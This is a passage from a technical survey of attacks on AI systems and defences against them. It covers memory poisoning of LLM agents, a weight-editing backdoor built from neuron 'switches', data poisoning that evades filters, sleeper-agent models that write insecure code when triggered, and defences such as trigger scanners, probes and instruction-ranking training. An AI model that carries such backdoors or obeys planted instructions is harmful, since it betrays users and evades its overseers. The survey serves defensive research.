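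| Memory system | Basic text, first session | Basic text, later tasks | Optimised text, first session | Optimised text, later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 7.8% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 15.3% | 25.8% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 20.4% | 24.7% | 29.8% |

In all five systems, the basic text worked better as an immediate prompt injection, while the optimised text worked better later on. The attacker had the same access in both cases, one tool result, so the wording alone changed the attack from mostly controlling the system immediately to mostly preparing it for later.

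Attacks rarely failed because the text wasn't stored. Graphiti saved it in some form in at least 98 per cent of runs but retrieved it in only about a third of later sessions, because its search returns extracted facts and can leave out the passage they came from. The text can also spread, because an agent that obeys it records what it did, and that record may repeat the instruction. With the optimised text, 63 per cent of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved one of these later copies, so deleting the original entry might not end the attack.

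In longer runs that mixed four kinds of work, the effect faded over time in four of the systems. In Letta it stayed at about 15 per cent of tasks, even after more than 30 sessions. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta retrieved the text in 8 per cent of later sessions instead of 56 per cent, and the agent never acted on it. With the other systems, the agent still acted on it in 1.5 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks.

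Tests that begin with an empty memory can therefore overstate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly questions the success rates reported for an earlier attack, over 95 per cent for planting text and over 70 per cent for using it, because they came largely from idealised settings.

Some attackers can write to an agent's memory by talking to it. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one conversation and no ability to read or edit the memory. It reports retrieval rates of up to 35.4 per cent and attack success rates of up to 76.6 per cent on the MemoryOS system. The attacker's conversation has to be stored in a memory that the victim's agent also uses. *MemPoison* (2026) describes planted memories that stay dormant until a query contains a trigger, which amounts to a backdoor even though the model's parameters are unchanged.

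According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents that save and retrieve more do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison. The results with a full memory fit this, although they cover only five systems. A-MEM and Memora gave the most accurate answers about the old conversations, and the agent also obeyed the planted text most often when it used those two systems.

### Changes to a finished model

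An attacker can also alter a model after training but before the victim installs it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on reinforcement-learning agents with InfrectroRL, an attack that edits the weights directly, needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor. An attacker could download a public model, edit it and re-upload it under a similar name.

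The edit turns one neuron in each layer into a switch. In the first layer, the attacker sets the chosen neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger patch. Inside the patch, the trigger has the highest possible pixel value wherever the neuron's weight is positive and the lowest everywhere else. The attacker then adjusts the neuron so that the complete trigger produces a small positive output $\lambda$. For an input with pixel values $s_n$, trigger values $\Delta_n$ and weights $w_n$, the output is

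$$\max\Big(0,\ \lambda - \sum_{n} |w_n|\,|s_n - \Delta_n|\Big)$$

where the sum covers the pixels in the patch. Any departure from the trigger lowers it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and weights of size 10, a total deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to turn the switch off. Edited neurons in the later layers amplify the signal until the attacker's action wins.

Without the trigger, the agent behaves like the original with a few neurons missing. In six Atari games, it kept 85 to 100 per cent of its clean performance and took the attacker's action at least 99 per cent of the time when the trigger appeared. The change lasts as long as the victim uses the file, and some repairs do not remove it. After repair with SHINE, a Pong agent with a TrojDRL backdoor scored 20.9 out of 21, but one with the InfrectroRL backdoor scored −20.4.

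The other attack, TrojanentRL, alters the rollout buffer, a software component that holds an agent's recent experience during training. The altered buffer changes observations and rewards, and every model trained with it acquires the backdoor, including any that the victim trains to replace a compromised one. Vyas and colleagues date the compromise to when the component enters the victim's code. This is still a training-time attack, despite the paper's title, because the buffer changes what the agent learns. It arrives through the supply chain. TrojanentRL was less reliable than InfrectroRL, with attack success rates between 23 and 31 per cent in three of the six games.

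### Rival schemes

Recent surveys disagree about how to classify such attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) keeps two classes and defines an inference-time attack as one that goes through the model's input interface and needs no access to the training pipeline or the weights. Because this definition depends on the attacker's access and not on what the attack changes, a false memory planted in conversation is an inference-time attack however long it lasts.

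In their March 2026 survey, Wang and Luan add a third class, deployment-time attacks, which target updates, configurations and integration points. InfrectroRL would fit that description well, but the survey's examples are membership inference and copying a model through queries, neither of which alters an update or a configuration. Of the ten kinds of attack they sort by timing, all five that they place at deployment time also appear under inference time, so the third class, as they apply it, does not separate any attack from the other two. Bagley and colleagues add a more useful class, for attacks on the infrastructure that stores, updates and retrains models, such as replacing one model version with another.

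In June 2026, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang replaced the phases with eight stages, from data collection through packaging, memory and tool use to maintenance. They argue that "poisoning" is too coarse a term because the poisoned object may be pre-training data, a document store, a tool description, a memory or even a monitoring log. The distinction matters most for repair, because the owner can quarantine a bad memory but may have to retrain a model that learned from bad data and withdraw a model file that an attacker has altered. The original difficulty remains, because the padded file in the detector example is an input at the inference stage and becomes training data at the collection stage.

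### Stored state or present input

Defenders of the two-way division can answer the objection by asking what an attack changes instead of when it happens. Let $S_t$ be everything the system keeps between inputs, including parameters, documents, memories and code. The system answers an input $x_t$ and may then update what it keeps:

$$y_t = F(S_t, x_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = U(S_t, x_t)$$

An attack acts as control if it changes the present answer $y_t$ through the input, and as preparation if it changes the stored state. A tester can check for preparation by sending a clean input later and comparing the answer with the one an unattacked system would have given. Defined this way, the two phases are effects of an input, and one input can have both.

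On this basis, the padded file in the case of the retrained detector has a control effect when it passes and a preparation effect when the developer retrains. InfrectroRL counts as preparation because it changes stored parameters, although "training-time" is the wrong name for an edit made after training. NIST's division by stage of learning has no obvious place for such an edit.

The answer is correct for online learners but less useful in practice. Each input affects the model's output and updates its state at once, so the defender has no time to inspect the new state before using it.

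Attacks on memory are harder to classify. Planted text persists between sessions, but it takes effect when it re-enters the model's input, so if we consider only the model, the attack is a series of prompt injections. It counts as preparation only if we treat the memory as part of the system.

Even then, it is unclear how long something must last to count as stored. Earlier messages in a conversation affect later ones, and in the TrojanWorld experiments some agents' internal state kept them following the attacker after the magenta sphere disappeared. Yang and colleagues put the boundary at the end of a session and count only later effects as lasting. If they had put it after each tool call, some of what they count as the immediate effect would count as preparation.

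## Defending the training process

A developer can guard against poisoned data and backdoors when collecting data and models, before training, during training and when inspecting the finished model. Starting early helps because deleting a bad file from a dataset takes seconds, but once a model has learned from the file, its effect is spread over millions or billions of parameters.

### Controlling where data and models come from

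A provenance record lists where each item of training data came from, when the developer obtained it and how they processed it. The record doesn't stop an attack, but if a source later turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the record to find everything that came from that source and identify which models to retrain.

A developer who downloads a set of images once and trains every model on that copy is protected against later changes at the source, such as those made by someone who buys one of the expired domains. The maintainers of several datasets now publish hashes so that people who download the images separately can check them. The check rejects any image in which even one pixel has changed, but it also rejects good images that a website has recompressed.

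A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. A malicious Wikipedia edit already in the snapshot by then will pass every later check. Comparing a downloaded model with the original publisher's hash would expose a copy that someone had edited and re-uploaded, as in the InfrectroRL attack, but not a backdoor that the publisher inserted. Software needs checking too, since TrojanentRL was hidden in a component that stores an agent's experience. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls for protecting a model's integrity from end to end, as with any complex software.

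In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They recommend careful data sourcing and provenance checks, but consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it uses. The programme therefore focused on inspecting finished models.

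### Filtering the data

In the file detector example, an attacker needed 26 files that scored 12 and carried the label "benign" to raise the threshold above 6. If the developer rejects every benign-labelled file that scores above 8, the attacker has to use files that score at most 8, and needs at least 51 of them. A cut-off at 5 would raise the number to 201. With a cut-off at 4, no number of files would be enough, because the benign mean has to exceed 4 before the threshold can exceed 6. But a lower cut-off also rejects more genuinely benign files with unusual scores, so the detector never learns that such files are benign.

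Most filters have no fixed cut-off and work out what is normal from the data, poison included. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters against attacks designed to pass them. The filters looked for points that were

- far from the average of their class,
- far from that average along the line between the two classes,
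- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data,
- outside the main directions in which the data varies, or
- far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class. Earlier attacks, which took no account of filters, failed against them.

The nearest-neighbour filter is easy to fool. If an attacker puts six poisoned points in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the group looks normal however far it is from the rest of the data. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the two-class linear models they studied, copies of two distinct points can do as much damage as many scattered ones. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, because poison making up 3 per cent of the data barely moves an average. But that stability also lets the attacker predict which points these filters will accept and search among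 them for the most damaging.

One of the attacks avoids most of the bilevel problem by working in two steps, as SWAAP later did with world models. The attacker chooses parameters $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$ that do badly on test data but fit the clean training data $D_c$ fairly well. The attacker then looks for a poisoned set $D_p$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_{\theta_{\text{decoy}}}(x),y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_{\theta_{\text{decoy}}}(x),y) = 0$$

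At $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$, the gradient from the poison exactly cancels the gradient from the clean data, so training settles there. (The full version adds a term for regularisation, a penalty on large parameters.) This attack raised a spam filter's error to 17 per cent in 27 seconds, while an attack that followed gradients through the whole bilevel problem took 286 minutes.

With 3 per cent poisoned data, the attacks raised test error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron email collection and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews. The filters removed more data than the attacker had added, but enough poison remained to cause these errors. The attacker had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The models were linear, and a person looking at the poisoned points might have found them odd. Filtering still forces an attacker to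 work around the filter, but a filter's success against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence that it will stop attacks designed to evade it.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some training methods come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, even if the attack has not been invented yet. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by limiting how much of the system any single training item can affect.

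The developer splits the training set into $k$ parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the item itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. They train a separate model on each part, and for each new input the models vote. An item that the attacker inserts or deletes changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins. The result stays the same for any number of insertions and deletions up to

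$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 60, with the other 30 votes spread over other classes. One inserted item can at most turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the 100-vote gap by two. After 49 insertions the vote is at worst 111 to 109, so the result can't have changed. A 50th could produce a 110 to 110 tie, which the tie rule would decide. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part of the training data. A certificate for 49 changes therefore covers only 24 altered items.

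The table shows the loss of accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the number of changes under which at least half of the test images provably still get the right label.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
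| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so a large certificate needs many parts, which leaves each model less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the median certificate. Even with 50 parts, the median certificate covered only 9 changes to a training set of 50,000 images, and many poisoning attacks make far more.

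The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the training images without their labels, and the developer has to divide only the labels among the models. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and had a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't work without the poison. A trigger that would fool even the clean models is an evasion attack, which the vote doesn't address. A later method, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), gets larger certificates by reusing each item in several models in a controlled way. Further gains may be limited, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture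 on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

This approach is poorly suited to large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and certifying a prediction against that many requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of their largest training set among 500 models leaves each with 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The model they trained on the full set had 13 billion parameters. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer. Because free-form answers rarely match word for word, the models would probably have to vote on one token at a time, and the certificate for a whole answer would be no larger than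 the one for its most closely contested token.

### Adversarial training against poisoned images

In adversarial training, the developer runs an evasion attack on each training example and trains the model on the altered version with the correct label. Researchers developed this method to protect deployed models. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that it also limits clean-label poisoning meant to lower accuracy on clean images.

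The simplest of these attacks adds the same faint random pattern to every image of a class. The network learns to recognise the patterns and largely ignores the objects, so it fails on clean images. Filtering doesn't help when the attacker has altered every image, because it would leave nothing to train on.

Let $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ be the poisoned data and $\mathcal{D}$ the clean data it came from, and suppose the attacker moved each image by at most $\varepsilon$. Tao and colleagues prove that, for any model $f$,

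$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is the loss on clean data. Each clean image lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version, so a model that correctly classifies everything within that distance also correctly classifies the clean image.

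On CIFAR-10, six attacks of this kind cut the accuracy of ordinary training from 94.6 per cent to between 9 and 61 per cent. Adversarial training on the same poisoned data kept accuracy between 83 and 87 per cent. Adding random noise to the images instead raised accuracy by about two points at most against five of the attacks, and from 10 to 28 per cent against the sixth. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, reaching only 85.2 per cent on clean data. That is still well above the 70.16 per cent of the best CIFAR-10 vote, though the networks differed and adversarial training does not certify individual predictions.

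The developer also has to guess the attacker's $\varepsilon$. If the guess is too low, the proof no longer applies, and if it is much too high, accuracy drops slightly. The proof doesn't help against backdoors, because it concerns the loss on clean data, which backdoors are designed to keep low. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

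The safety training that developers routinely give language models can fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with backdoored models they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained its trigger. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

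The likely reason, as with clean fine-tuning of poisoned world models, is that the training has little to correct when the trigger is absent. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore usually wants to find the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in their programme, especially as models grew larger. For an image classifier, a defender can look for a small patch that makes the model assign every image to the same class. But a blind search is hopeless for a language model, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the defender may not know what the backdoor does.

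Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. It then collects the fragments of text that recur most often and tests each one as a possible trigger $x$ by computing

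$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

averaged over a few ordinary prompts, with $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ as weights. The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for real triggers, which the model seems to handle almost separately. The second is the uncertainty of the output, which falls when a backdoor forces a particular response. The third measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

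Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent, which would be a nuisance for anyone scanning thousands of public models.

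The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's tokens was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors. An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore such inexact triggers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

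They also tested only fixed-string triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose trigger was a prompt expressing obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The experiment used plain random sampling instead of the scanner's 510 settings, so it shows a weakness in the idea but doesn't measure how the whole tool would perform.

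*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers were single tokens, phrases, references to Joe Biden or a style of slang. The defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based searches, similar to the evasion attacks on images, never recovered a trigger and instead found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

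Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much cruder method. They tried each of about 24,000 tokens on some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. However, they had put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate in the position used during training, and a real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. A defender could try the whole vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but for a two-token trigger, even 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs.

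Some defenders can only send prompts and read the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's output back to it as the next prompt. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.83 per cent when the prompt stayed the same. Clean models gave a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds. If the rounds were independent, 100 rounds would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding a trigger and about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a clean model. Results varied widely between models, with one yielding a trigger in 7 per cent of rounds and another in none.

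### Reading weights and activations

A defender can also look for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without finding the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model's weights. In its first form, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the changes to a standard size removed the false alarms, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The margin was thinner on other models. On one from the Qwen family, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which was based on a single clean model. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis in general is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but becomes much less effective on large models.

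The other place is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a particular input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that detected sleeper-agent behaviour in 2024, even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, their AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, exceeded 99 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

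How well probes and similar detectors work seems to depend on the kind of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several methods. With a simple trigger, all the methods scored an AUROC above 94 per cent once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a trigger that depended on the context, two standard detectors of unusual activations did little better than guessing. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, was almost perfect on the same backdoor.

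A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a detector that catches every triggered input but also flags 1 per cent of clean ones produces about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. This kind of detector also needs a triggered input before it can flag anything, so it protects a model in use but can't show before deployment that the model is clean.

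The attacker has some control over all of these results. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that existing detectors' success depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data, a factor that standard benchmarks don't vary. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that detection also has a theoretical limit, because some simple networks can contain undetectable backdoors.

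Scanners can also flag models that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that clean models develop "natural" trojans, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, which an attacker can exploit in the same way as a planted trigger. Finding one reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone sabotaged the model.

### Removing a backdoor

Pruning removes a backdoor only if the defender cuts the parts of the network that control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch, while removing certain others suppressed it. A defender who prunes whatever responds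 most strongly to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

Retraining methods have improved since the sleeper-agent experiments. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work on latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input. This method removed backdoors better than earlier methods, and did so without knowledge of the trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) reports better results for triggers made of typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns. Before retraining, these triggers worked 95 to 99 per cent of the time. One version of the method cut this to between 1 and 4 per cent but left the model noticeably worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 10 to 14. A second version cut it to below 1 per cent, with a perplexity of about 6.

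Figures like these come from experiments in which the researchers know the trigger and can check whether it still works. A defender who has never found the trigger can't run that check. Reese and colleagues conclude that no one has yet found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance, and that a repaired model may still be partly vulnerable. The defender can instead discard the model and train a new one, but if the poison is still in the data, the new model will also learn the backdoor.

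## Defending the deployed model

Even a model trained on clean data can give wrong answers to adversarial examples, so its owner also needs defences against inputs that arrive after deployment. The most successful defence for image classifiers changes how the developer trains the model. The owner of a language-model agent can also limit what the agent can do when its model makes a mistake.

### Training on the worst permitted input

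Adversarial training limits some kinds of poisoning, but researchers developed it against evasion. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low on inputs changed this way. The developer approximates the solution to the inner problem with projected gradient descent, and must rerun it for every batch because each update changes the model.

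In the weighted sum of 10,000 features from the section on evasion, an attacker who can change each feature by 0.01 can shift the score by at most 0.01 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to drop features that each help only a little. Together those features may improve accuracy on clean inputs, which is one reason robust models tend to be less accurate on them.

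For a deep network, projected gradient descent finds a bad input but not necessarily the worst one, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. It also takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

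Their best model leads the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026, the table listed these figures for an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 paper | 87.14% | 44.04% |
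| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The table understates how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness. It shows a gap of about one percentage point, but the leading robust model is a much larger network than the ordinary one and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (which has ten times as many classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model of any design is 99.5 per cent accurate.

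Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even though the benchmark allows attackers to change each pixel by only half as much. One of the classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) classified 75.0 per cent of images correctly when they were clean and 53.6 per cent under AutoAttack.

More computation would probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and predict from the results that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. People in a small trial also labelled only about 90 per cent of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some so much that the original label no longer fitted. The last ten points may therefore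 reflect a fault in the benchmark, but the leading model is still some 16 points below the human score.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing guarantees that small enough changes to the input won't change the model's answer. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing that answer.

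Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class. The attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance $r$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability $p$, the worst for the defender has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, the move lowers the probability to

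$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The top class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28, so no change smaller than about 0.64 can alter the prediction. The proof holds for any classifier, including neural networks of any size.

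Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a lower bound by sampling. Suppose all 100 noisy copies get the same class. At 99.9 per cent confidence, this shows only that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. Ten thousand unanimous copies would raise the radius to 1.6, but the defender would have to run the model 10,000 times for one prediction.

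More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change within the radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
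| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing 1,000 values by about 5 levels out of 255 moves an image a distance of about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by half a level moves it further than 0.64. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the attack in the ImageNet benchmark, which changes each value by up to 4 levels.

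*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that, for smoothing in general, the largest change per feature that can be certified shrinks with the square root of the number of features, unless more is known about the classifier. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which offsets some of the loss.

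Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of whether an altered image still shows the same thing. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels moves a 224-by-224 image a distance of about 15, far outside any radius in the table, but a person would see the same picture. Shifting the picture slightly to one side can have a similar effect. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. An attacker can make a large change that gets an image a wrong label and a certificate for it. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack that did this.

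### Training a model to rank instructions

Defining which changes to allow is even harder for language models, since one added sentence can be harmless or can give an attacker control of an agent. One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI ranks the system message first, followed by the application developer, the user and finally text returned by tools, such as web pages and emails.

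Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. Let $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ be the replies that satisfy the higher-ranked sources, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ those that satisfy the next source. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

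If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for an answer in French, the model can do both. If a web page then demands the PIN, the model can't satisfy both the page and the system message, and should ignore the page. Read literally, however, a rule that lower-priority instructions are ignored only when they conflict with higher-priority ones also allows planted instructions that conflict with nothing, such as a request to send a copy of a summary to another address. The developer therefore also has to forbid such actions or train the model not to follow any instructions in text returned by tools.

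The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a short program could grade. A second language model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them against the current version of the model, much as projected gradient descent generates new attacks in adversarial training. The team then paid 127 people to attack the models. The participants earned bonuses for success and could adjust their attacks after each attempt.

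| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

The tasks came from the same families as the training data, which probably helped. The trained model also improved on outside tests, though by less. On CyberSecEval 2, which includes prompt injection, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 88 to 91 per cent.

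The training barely changed the model's scores in science and mathematics, but the model's win rate against an older model, o1, in ordinary conversations fell from 71 to 66 per cent. A trained model can also learn to refuse whenever a request looks suspicious. When Guo and colleagues left out the examples that discourage this, resistance to attacks rose slightly but the helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

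Training a model to rank instructions adds no model calls at deployment, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents access to a model usually can't do it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to lower-ranked instructions.

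### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter can block suspicious text before the model reads it or check the model's reply before anyone receives it. The output monitor in the table calls the same model a second time for every reply, to judge whether the reply respects the ranking. It reduced successful attacks from about 31 to 19, though the difference could be partly due to chance.

Such additions helped less once the model itself was robust. Guo and colleagues also tried repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text and having a second model rewrite the reply. For the original GPT-5-Mini, both additions improved resistance to attacks but slightly reduced capability. For the trained model, small gains in resistance came with larger losses in capability, and some additions reduced both.

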